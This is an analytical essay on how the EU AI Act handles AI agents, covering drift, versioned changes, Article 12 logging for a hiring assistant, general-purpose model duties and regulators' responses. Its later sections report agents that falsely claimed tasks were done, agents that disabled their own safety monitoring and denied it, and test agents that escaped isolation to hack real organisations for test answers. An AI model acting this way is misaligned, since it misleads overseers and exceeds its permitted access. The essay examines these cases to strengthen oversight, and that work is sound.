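No vendor has clearly broken the rule. The scorer changed as planned and improved. The monitor got worse, but a change in its inputs does not clearly count as a change to the monitor. The combination has changed, but nobody had assessed it in the first place.

One response is to treat the four systems as one, as the Commission's draft classification guidelines do for some linked systems. The scorer's update would then be a change to the combined system that no plan for that system had covered. But the combined system would need a provider. The hospital is the obvious candidate because it connected the parts, but it may lack the information to assess them.

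A more modest response is to rely on the provider's monitoring after the sale. Under Article 72, this must include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the monitor's vendor should watch for shifts in the risk scores the monitor receives. That might catch the problem, but only after some patients had received delayed warnings.

An agent with an open toolset is in the same position as the monitor whenever it calls an outside service. If the background-check company changes how it matches names, the office assistant can start ruling out different people even though its own code hasn't changed. The hospital knows which four systems it has connected, but the assistant's vendor may not know which services its customers' copies are using.

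### Can a provider sell an agent whose drift it cannot trace?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that a provider that cannot detect drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, and therefore cannot meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging, and monitoring after the sale.

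The argument depends mostly on the premise that these requirements oblige a provider to detect drift, which the text supports fairly well. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which a provider cannot maintain without checking. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify a substantial modification. A provider with no means of noticing such a modification would struggle to claim compliance with either article.

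Nannini and colleagues' conclusion applies only to high-risk agents whose drift is "untraceable", so it rules out certain designs rather than all high-risk agents. The vendor can remove the main sources of drift inside the product by fixing the model version, clearing the memory after each task and limiting the agent to a closed list of tools. It can also allow some drift and measure it. Nannini and colleagues describe a minimum approach in which the provider saves versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compares its behaviour with the assessed version, and reassesses it when the difference passes a threshold.

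It is less certain how well providers can measure drift, because an agent's output varies by chance from run to run. Suppose the assistant made errors on 5% of applications when the vendor assessed it, and each month the vendor tests a copy of it, including its memory, on 400 applications. If the error rate hasn't changed, the vendor should expect 20 errors, but anything from about 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. If the rate had doubled to 10%, the vendor would probably see about 40 errors and know that something was wrong. If it had risen to 6%, the vendor would expect 24, which is within the normal range. To detect that rise four times out of five, it would need about 3,900 test applications.

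Test sets of that size are feasible for a narrow task with clear answers. They are much harder to build for "help fill the post", and harder still when several agents work together. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Rath that introduced an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents. Rath found that their degradation was measurable but nonlinear, so a few months of stable results would not guarantee stability the next month. Nannini and colleagues also argue that no published evaluation tools can yet demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems. If so, their conclusion is strongest for those systems and much weaker for a single agent with one well-defined job.

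The high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026, but in April the paper called the requirements "already binding" and presented its conclusion as the current legal position. Elsewhere, it says more carefully that the requirements bind systems marketed after the applicable dates. The Digital Omnibus then moved the date for hiring agents to December 2027. As of December 2026, these requirements do not stop anyone from selling a hiring agent with untraceable drift, though the paper's argument is a plausible forecast of what will be unlawful a year from now.

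### Agents sold before the rules apply

Some agents may go longer without having to meet the requirements, because the transitional rule in Article 111(2), as amended, exempts most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The provider must then meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment.

The article does not define a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the concept as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, but a system sold before the rules apply may never have had one. Without that assessment, the provider has no plan to rely on, and the test, strictly applied, would make any change that affects compliance significant, including routine retraining.

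The recital that explains the amendment, in the official text on EUR-Lex, is also unclear about minor design changes. It allows a provider to keep selling the same type and model "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", which implies that any design change ends the exemption, but it then refers to a significant change. Minor changes should probably not end the exemption, because the article itself requires significant ones.

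For agents, the exemption depends largely on whether adding a tool changes the design. The vendor could argue that it designed the assistant to accept new tools, so connecting one doesn't alter the design. On that view, the exemption would favour the products whose abilities change most after the sale. An assistant launched in November 2027 could gain a face-recognition service, a credit database and a personality test over the next two years and remain exempt, while a closed product that needed a redesign to do the same things would have to comply.

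An authority could treat adding a tool as a design change if the tool affects compliance as much as a redesign would. This reading fits recital 177 better and would avoid rewarding open toolsets. But it stretches the meaning of "design", especially when the customer connected the tool and the vendor did nothing.

In practice, many agents may not keep the exemption for long, because their vendors will need to replace the underlying model. Replacing the model looks much more like a design change than connecting a tool does, but a vendor that never did it would soon be selling an outdated product. If the vendor rents the model from another company, that company may also retire the old version and force a replacement.

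### An experiment with tested and versioned changes

If gradual change is hard to assess, a provider could try to make every change a separate, recorded event. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes this for agents that help banks make credit decisions. The agent may alter only its harness, meaning its instructions, tool-calling logic and the way it combines predefined checks. The model's weights stay fixed. Each proposed change must pass a test, and the system writes the result to a tamper-evident log before the change takes effect.

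Akhtyamov simulated a compliance check that flags bank customers for review, partly according to how much of a company they own. Each run contained 23,000 alerts, and the flagging rule changed 70% of the way through. In some runs the ownership threshold rose from 25% to as much as 50%, and in others certain kinds of alert no longer counted. In the hardest runs, the threshold applied to a person's effective stake along a chain of companies. Someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 24% in the second company, so the old rule would flag them but the new one would not.

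After each rule change, the old agent flagged too many people. One part of the system proposed small edits to the existing check. If those kept failing, another part proposed replacing it with a different check from a fixed library. Every proposal went through the same gate, which tried it on past cases relabelled under the new rule. A change passed only if it met two conditions:

- It reduced the targeted kind of error by a statistically significant amount.
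- It turned no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones.

One rejected proposal shows why the second condition matters. Under it, the agent would have stopped treating a formal designation, one of the five types of alert, as grounds for a flag. On 4,561 cases that deserved no flag, the proposal removed 287 false alarms and added four, a net improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers (12.9%) wrong, mostly by clearing people the agent should have flagged.

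Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of those admitted increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. It admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In the middle setting, where some alerts no longer counted, both versions cut false alarms from 36.9% to 2.0%. With the gate, the agent missed 1.8% of the cases it should have flagged, compared with an average of 79.7% under the simpler check. The difference arose because reviewers saw every false alarm but only 5% of the cleared cases, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging people.

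The gate also blocked some good changes. In the most severe version of the ownership-chain problem, it rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% allowed the agent to recover in all ten runs without letting a harmful change through. When the past cases kept their old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times. A person therefore still has to write the new rule before the agent can adapt to it.

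Akhtyamov connects the design to Article 43(4). Because the possible edits, the library and the admission test are fixed, a provider could describe them in the technical documentation before the sale and argue that it had determined every later change in advance. The argument is reasonable, but no supervisor has reviewed it. Article 43(4) also covers only systems that continue to learn, so an authority would have to accept that editing instructions counts as learning, or rely on the exclusion of planned changes in Article 3(23).

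The experiment supports the gate more than the agent. It involved no language model, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. A simple program applied the rules, and another picked changes at random from a fixed list. The library always contained the right replacement. All the data were synthetic, and the share of cleared cases that reviewers checked was an assumption. The finding of no harmful admissions is weak evidence because the separate past cases came from the same stream as the ones the gate used. The data did not include protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so the experiment could not test for discrimination. The design also does not protect against a model maker changing a hosted model while the harness stays the same.

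The office assistant would be harder to control in this way. The credit agent had a written rule that determined the right answer in every past case, but no such rule exists for who should get an interview. The vendor could still record each new tool as a change and, before the assistant used the tool, rerun its tests of individual steps, such as reading qualifications. The background-check service would then have had to pass those tests before it received any applicant's name.

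## What must an agent's logs record, and what can they prove?

Suppose one of the 195 applicants who heard nothing asks the employer why. The manager saw only five invitations, so the employer needs a record of what the assistant did. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but for recruitment it lists no items that the log must contain. A good log can show which tools the assistant called, what data it sent them and what came back, but it is much weaker evidence of why the model chose those steps.

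### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The vendor must therefore build logging into the assistant, and other articles require the vendor and the employer to keep the logs. Article 12 does not expressly stop an employer from switching logging off, but the vendor can require it in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges deployers to follow.

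The log must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. To do so, it must be able to record events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after the sale;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

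For a hiring system, the most demanding logging requirement concerns risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. But the provider decides which events are relevant to those risks.

Article 12 sets detailed minimum logging requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. Systems that do this must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 normally requires at least two such verifiers to confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it.

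This list would not work well in the rules on recruitment. It covers the inputs that led to a match because people who are wrongly matched may be stopped or arrested. In hiring, the people at risk are mostly those the system rejects. With 200 candidates, a log that followed the biometric model would cover the five who succeeded and leave out the other 195.

Engineering advice on Article 12 also tends to assume a simpler product. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends keeping records of the training data and the steps that produced the model, as well as an inference log, which records each time the model produces an output. This suits a company that trains its own CV scorer, but the office assistant's vendor uses another company's model and has no such training records. An inference log would capture the tool calls the model writes and the results it receives, but not what a tool did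 in between.

These duties apply only if the assistant is high-risk. In the shared-inbox example, where the assistant archived 52 applications unasked, the high-risk rules may not have required anyone to keep a log.

### Who keeps which records, and for how long?

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) divides the records between the provider and the deployer:

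| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration of conformity | Provider (Article 18) | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Logs under the provider's control | Provider (Article 19) | As long as suits the intended purpose, and at least six months |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer (Article 26(6)) | As long as suits the intended purpose, and at least six months |
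| Data on the system's performance in use | Provider (Article 72) | Collected throughout the system's life, with no separate retention period |

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. An authority can demand the provider's logs with a reasoned request, but only those the provider controls.

Who controls the logs depends on where the assistant runs. If the vendor hosts it, the vendor probably has most of the logs. If it runs on the employer's own servers, the employer has them. A third party may have other useful records, such as the model maker's log of the requests its model received.

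The minimum retention period is ten years for design documents and six months for logs. Suppose the assistant sorts the applications in March 2028 and both companies delete their logs after six months. An authority that receives a complaint in October can still find out how the vendor designed the assistant, but not how it sorted the applications. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain data, but an order in October would come too late. However, the retention period for logs must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is a good argument for keeping hiring logs for as long as rejected applicants can bring a claim.

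It is also unclear whether the vendor must keep old versions of its technical documentation. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date. Article 18 requires it to keep documents about changes only where a notified body approved the changes, and recruitment systems have no notified body. If an agent's tools change every few weeks, the documentation that would help to explain a decision made in March is the version from March. A careful vendor would keep every version and record the current version number in each log entry.

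### A log of the recruitment task

The hiring task illustrates how much the contents of a log matter. Suppose the assistant completes it in five tool calls. Its script scores all 200 applicants and selects the top 20. The background-check service returns adverse records for six of them, and the assistant invites the five highest-ranked of the remaining 14 in a single call to the email tool.

| Thin log | What a fuller log would add |
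| --- | --- |
| 10:02 Document search: success | The manager's request, the search terms, and the 200 files found |
| 10:04 Code execution: success | The whole script and the score of every applicant |
| 10:05 New tool connected: success | The service's address, description and version, and the permission that allowed the connection |
| 10:06 Background check: success | The 20 names sent, the replies, and the six applicants ruled out |
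| 10:08 Email: success | The five messages and who approved them, if anyone did |

Each entry in the fuller log would also record the model and assistant versions, the user account the assistant was acting under, and the request or earlier step that led to the call.

Suppose the script ranked an applicant fourth, but the assistant ruled her out because the background-check service returned a fraud conviction belonging to another woman with the same name. The thin log shows only that a background check ran successfully at 10:06, not that it included her. The fuller log shows that she ranked fourth, that the assistant sent her name without her date of birth, and that the conviction it received was for someone born in a different year. With this information, the employer can correct the mistake and check whether the service confused any of the other five applicants with someone else.

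Another applicant came 140th because the script took ten points off anyone with a career gap of more than a year. The employer can rerun the stored script on her CV and get the same score. If it reruns the script without the deduction for all applicants, it may find that she would have come 18th and reached the next stage. This step is the easiest in the task to explain because the assistant wrote its criteria as ordinary code. If the model had instead read the 200 CVs and scored each one directly, the log would contain the scores but no rule that produced them.

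Storage would not be a serious obstacle, since the 200 CVs take up only one megabyte at about five kilobytes of text each. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. This matters more for a system that handles thousands of requests a second than for one that fills a vacancy.

Even the fuller log can omit actions if it has only one entry per tool call. A script can contact an outside website 200 times in a single run, and the log would show one successful code execution. To record those connections, the vendor would have to log network activity where the code runs, as well as the model's tool calls.

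### Does the thin log comply?

The vendor could reasonably defend the thin log. The assistant records it automatically. It shows errors and times of use, which help with monitoring, and it shows that a new tool was connected, which could be a substantial modification. Article 12 does not name anything else that a recruitment log must contain.

The case against the thin log is stronger. Logging must cover events relevant to identifying risks to fundamental rights, and nobody could detect discrimination from a record of five successful tool calls. The thin log is therefore inadequate, but this argument relies on the words "relevant" and "appropriate", which don't specify how much more the vendor must record.

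*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a much stricter standard, under which even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that people do not properly exercise. For example, a log entry might show that the manager approved the shortlist at 10:07, but not that she had it open for eight seconds and never looked at the rejected candidates.

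This is persuasive as engineering advice, but it goes beyond the text of Article 12. The legislators required a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests they did not think the general rule already required one for every high-risk system. An authority might still expect some record of approvals where the vendor relies on human approval to control a risk.

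### Recording what happened and explaining why

Article 12 is about recording events. The Act deals with explanations elsewhere, and in less demanding terms than one might expect.

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any technical capabilities that help explain the output. If a deployer relies on the output of a high-risk system under Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 generally gives that person the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

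An adequate explanation for the applicant with the common name might be that the assistant ranked her fourth, then ruled her out because a background-check service had attached a conviction to her name. Article 86 would not require the employer to explain how the model's internal calculations led it to look for one.

The Act therefore requires a record of events and, for many affected people, an explanation of the decision. But it does not expressly require the record to be good enough to support the explanation. An employer with the thin log could owe this applicant an explanation it cannot give. This is another reason to read Article 12 as requiring more than the thin log.

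Some models write out their reasoning before they call a tool, and a vendor can store that text. It is useful evidence of what information the model had and what it appeared to be trying to do, but it does not prove what caused the decision. A model might write that an applicant lacks experience and still score the same CV higher under a different name. The vendor can find out whether the name affected the score only by changing it and running the step again.

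### Runs that nobody can repeat exactly

Akhtyamov, whose simulated credit agent could change only its instructions and tool logic, distinguishes auditable changes from reproducible behaviour. A log can make a change to an agent auditable by showing what changed, which test it passed and which account deployed it, but this does not make the agent's later behaviour reproducible. The same configuration can behave differently if the model's maker updates the model, the settings that control its randomness drift, a tool returns different data, or stored information changes.

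Akhtyamov argues that to reproduce a hosted model's behaviour, a company would need fixed model versions and settings, recorded tool responses, and regular tests on a fixed set of prompts to reveal unannounced changes. The vendor of the office assistant can record the tool responses itself, but it depends on the model's maker to keep the old version available.

With these records, the vendor can investigate what caused the rejection even if no two runs are identical. It could repeat the final selection 100 times with the fraud conviction in the applicant's file and 100 times without it. If she received an invitation in three of the first 100 runs and 88 of the second, the conviction almost certainly caused the difference. A single rerun would show much less, because the assistant might have rejected her by chance.

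This method stops working once the model's maker retires the version that made the decision. The vendor could run the test on the new version, but it would be testing a different model. An employer that receives a complaint about a hiring agent therefore has good reason to run such tests promptly.

### Records held by other companies

The assistant can log what it sent to the background-check service and what it received, but not how the service matched the name to a conviction. Only the service's operator has that information, and the AI Act's logging rules do not apply to the service if it is ordinary database software.

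A written agreement under Article 25(4) could give the vendor access to the tool operator's records, but the two may have no agreement if the assistant found the tool during a task. The vendor's best option is then to save each of the tool's replies in full, along with the tool description that the model received, because the operator can change that description later.

When agents delegate tasks, an investigator may have to trace them through several companies' logs. In the earlier example, in which a vetting company's agent searched social media through a third company, the assistant's log would contain one request and one reply. The vetting company may have its own log, but the Act requires one only if its agent is a high-risk system. Even if all three companies keep good records, an investigator has to work out which entry in one log led to which entry in another. With hundreds of similar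 requests an hour, timestamps alone would not be enough to match them.

The simplest solution is for the assistant to attach a reference number to the manager's request, and for each agent and tool to copy that number into its own log. Article 12 does not require this, and the assistant cannot force another company's software to do it. Some scholars have proposed identifiers for agents, which would also help show whose agent made a request.

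A fuller log also stores a second copy of 200 CVs and 20 background checks where more people may be able to read them. Data-protection law limits how much of this the companies may store and for how long. Instead of a copy, the vendor could store a digital fingerprint of each CV, which is a short code calculated from its contents. The fingerprint would show whether a CV provided later is the one the assistant read. But if the employer has deleted the CV, the fingerprint cannot show what was in it.

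### Agents that misreport their own actions

The assistant's own account of what happened would be a poor substitute for a log if an employer needed to find out. In the vending-machine experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude misled company staff and at one point offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Shapira and colleagues (2026) studied agents deployed with access to real tools and found cases in which an agent reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

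These individual cases do not show how often agents give false reports, but they do show that a vendor should not let an agent write the official record of its own actions. In the office assistant, the software that runs each tool call can write the log entry, so the record of an email would come from the software that sent it and would not depend on the model's later report.

The OpenAI cases suggest that the agent must also be unable to change or disable the log. Otherwise, an assistant that can run code and has broad access to the employer's files might delete the log while clearing disk space, without intending to hide anything. The vendor should store the log where the assistant's account cannot alter it. The vendor can also have the software write a log entry before each call and refuse to run the call if the entry cannot be written.

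Akhtyamov's design makes later tampering detectable by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone deletes the 10:06 background check from the log, the fingerprint in the 10:08 entry no longer matches the entry before it. Akhtyamov's experiments produced 540 such logs with 43,814 entries, and all of them passed verification.

That result confirms that the chains were intact, but the test did not involve anyone trying to forge them. A vendor with full control of a log could delete an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and produce a new chain that passes. An outside party that regularly received a copy of the latest fingerprint could detect this. Even then, the chain would prove only that nobody had altered the entries since that copy was made, not that the entries were true when written or that the software had recorded every action.

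### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after the sale, and logs are an obvious source of data for this. But the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and a vendor whose assistant runs on its customers' servers may receive very little. Deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but Osborne Clarke's text contains no general duty to send the provider their logs. A vendor that needs the logs should require them in its contracts.

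The provider must also write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the rules on recruitment systems begin to apply, so vendors will have to design most of their logging before they see the guidance.

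Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent could qualify. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the same company makes both the system and the underlying model, the report generally goes to the AI Office instead.

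An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. But reporting deadlines start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. With the thin log, an employer could reject women at twice the rate of men for a year without noticing, and no deadline would start. The companies with the poorest records may therefore report the fewest incidents, so an authority should not take a lack of reports as evidence that an agent is safe.

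After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings. This rule restricts investigators, but it does not expressly cover the changes that an agent with stored memories can make to itself through ordinary use. The vendor would therefore be wise to save a copy of the assistant's memory, tool list and permissions as soon as it learns of a problem. The employer may also have to stop using the assistant, because Article 26(5) requires it to suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk.

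Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to supervise agents and intervene in their actions. Log requests and incident reports both have this weakness. They can help an authority find out what happened to the 195 applicants, but usually only after the employer has filled the post.

### What the draft logging standards cover

Two standards could settle much of what a recruitment log must contain. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems generally, and prEN 18229-1 is the European standard intended to support Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Both were unfinished in June 2026, with the international standard at final draft and the European one at enquiry.

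The ISO/IEC draft of 2025 groups the events that should trigger a log entry into three categories:

- events in normal operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and user requests and their outcomes;
- findings from automated monitoring, such as bias, drift, or inputs outside the system's intended field;
- actions by people overseeing the system.

It also distinguishes what a log must contain from what it should contain, and addresses access to logs by users, providers and third parties. One clause covers monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies, which would be useful if an agent interfered with it.

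None of the draft's headings for these triggers is specifically about tool calls, which could matter a great deal for agents. The manager made one request, "help fill the post", and the outcome was five invitations. A log of only user requests and outcomes would omit the script and the background check. A vendor could treat each tool call as an event in normal operation, but it would be better if the final text required this.

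The European draft, from CEN and CENELEC, follows Article 12 more closely. It has separate clauses on events that point to risks, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help the provider and the deployer with monitoring. Connecting a new tool is an obvious candidate for the clause on modifications. Other clauses cover retention, privacy and the protection of logs. The draft also lists the international standard as a normative reference, so a company following the European standard must also follow at least some of the international one.

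The separate draft standard on human oversight may partly cover records of human approval. The German standards body opened that draft for public comment until 7 October 2026. The vendor may need both standards to decide what to record when a manager approves a shortlist.

No fixed list of events to log can cover an open toolset. The ISO/IEC draft says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this can change as the system interacts with others. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, but reassessment comes too late for the first use of a new tool. If the assistant connects to the background-check service at 10:05 and rules out six people at 10:06, nobody has time in between to decide what to record. The vendor could avoid this by recording every call to an unfamiliar tool in full, within the limits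 of data-protection law, and reducing the detail only after someone has reviewed what the tool does.

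## What do the duties on makers of general-purpose models add?

The duties described so far fall on the office assistant's vendor and on the employer, and most apply only if the assistant is high-risk. The company that made the underlying model has its own duties under Chapter V of the Act, which apply whatever the assistant's intended purpose. They took effect on 2 August 2025, more than two years before the rules on hiring systems will. Because they deal with what a model can do in general, they are better suited to dangers such as hacking than to an unfair shortlist. In 2026, agents being tested at three companies got into other organisations' computers, and lawyers disagree about whether Chapter V covers such tests.

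### What Chapter V requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the copyright policy must respect opt-outs from text and data mining, and the training summary must follow an AI Office template. Makers of open-source models can be partly exempt, but only if their model poses no systemic risk. For agents, the information that model makers must give other companies matters most. The office assistant's vendor did not train the model and needs to know, for instance, how reliably the model follows instructions when it has many tools to choose from.

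Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

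Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example to public safety or fundamental rights. One employer's unfair treatment of 195 applicants would not qualify. The same bias in a model behind thousands of hiring tools might qualify, but the model's maker would struggle to test for it because it could depend on each employer's prompts and data.

### Where tools come in

The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less computing power. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria, which include the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission considers that either of these can be decisive.

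This criterion is hard to apply to open toolsets, because a model has no tools until the vendor, the user or the agent attaches them. If one customer connects a model to a calendar and another connects it to a code interpreter and a payment service, it is unclear which toolset the Commission should consider. It would make most sense for the Commission to assess how well the model uses tools in general, since its maker can measure that before release.

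Tools also matter in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Commission's guidance on agents points to several passages in the code's safety and security chapter, including one under which signatories should test a model with software and tools like those in its expected use. This matters because a model that can only chat might give a vague answer about how to break into a server, while the same model with a code interpreter can try something, read the error message and try again.

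The maker of the office assistant's model could therefore test the model with a browser, email and code execution, but not with the employer's documents or the background-check service that the assistant would find a year later. The maker could still study how the model treats unfamiliar tools in general. Suppose it gives the model 100 tasks involving invented services, and the model sends personal data to an unapproved service in 30 of them. The vendor would learn from this that the assistant needs a permission check, but not that one real service mixes up people who share a name.

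After release, a maker that hosts its own model can learn more about which kinds of tools people attach to it, within the limits of its contracts and data-protection law. Customers' software sends the maker descriptions of the tools with each request. A maker that publishes its model for others to run does not get this information. Chapter V requires makers to inform the companies that build on their models, but it does not require those companies to tell the maker which tools they have connected.

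### Tests that reached other organisations

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own and ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an isolated environment without internet access, with its usual safety filters turned off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI later found in a technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

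Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported that Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 past runs. It found six problematic runs in three incidents, the earliest in April. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model.

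Google made a similar disclosure on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating the access as within the test's scope. Soares also mentions an earlier incident, in May, when OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

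On the reported figures, about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's test runs went wrong. At that rate, a company that ran 3,000 tests would have only about a one-in-eight chance of seeing at least one failure. The tests measured hacking ability, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary office work, but it shows how a serious failure can be too rare for a normal testing programme to find.

The OpenAI incident is also a warning about closed toolsets, which stay closed only if code runs in an isolated environment, because OpenAI's isolation failed. The office assistant's vendor would face a smaller risk, since it would keep the safety filters on and would not ask the assistant to hack anything. But it should still test the isolation instead of relying on its description in the technical documentation.

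### How the Commission responded

By 21 September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts who advise on the Act, that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes that day's session as a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

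OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked both how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by then, and a spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

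### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

Three provisions could put these incidents outside the Act:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds and uses with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose".
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service.
- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market.

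The companies' best argument is that Article 2(8) exempts internal tests of unreleased models. The exemption contains no exception for tests that go badly. Also, under Article 2(1), a system can come under the Act when its provider puts it into service, but a model does so only when its provider places it on the market. If an unreleased research model is not legally a general-purpose model, its maker cannot have breached the duties that apply to makers of those models. A policy reason also supports the companies' argument, since they test for dangerous abilities to find them before release, and the law should not discourage that.

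Pistillo (2025) makes the fullest argument on the other side, though it predates the incidents. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a company can bring a model under the Act by using it internally. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. An agent is a model built into a system, so if a company's staff already use an unreleased agent for their daily work, Article 2(8) does not exempt later tests of it, because they no longer come before marketing.

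This argument has weak points. If staff used the agent only in California, it was not for use "in the Union", and Pistillo would have to rely on other parts of Article 2(1), for example by showing that EU-based staff used the agent's output. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service, as long as this use does not affect people's rights. Because a recital cannot override an article, a court might also hold that internal use is not "placing on the market" in any ordinary sense.

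Pistillo is more convincing on Article 2(6). The word "sole" makes it narrow, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it is small in scale and done under controlled conditions. Training a deliberately flawed model to study the flaw would probably qualify, but improving the training of a commercial model would not. He acknowledges that scale is an imperfect guide, because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, and that research on general methods often ends up in products. Still, a company that tests the hacking abilities of a model it plans to sell is hardly doing so for science alone, so it would do better to rely on Article 2(8).

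Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator might also reply that OpenAI's test became such testing once its agents reached Hugging Face. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the Act has no general definition of real-world conditions, which leaves some room for this argument. But the Act uses the phrase for temporary trials that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside.

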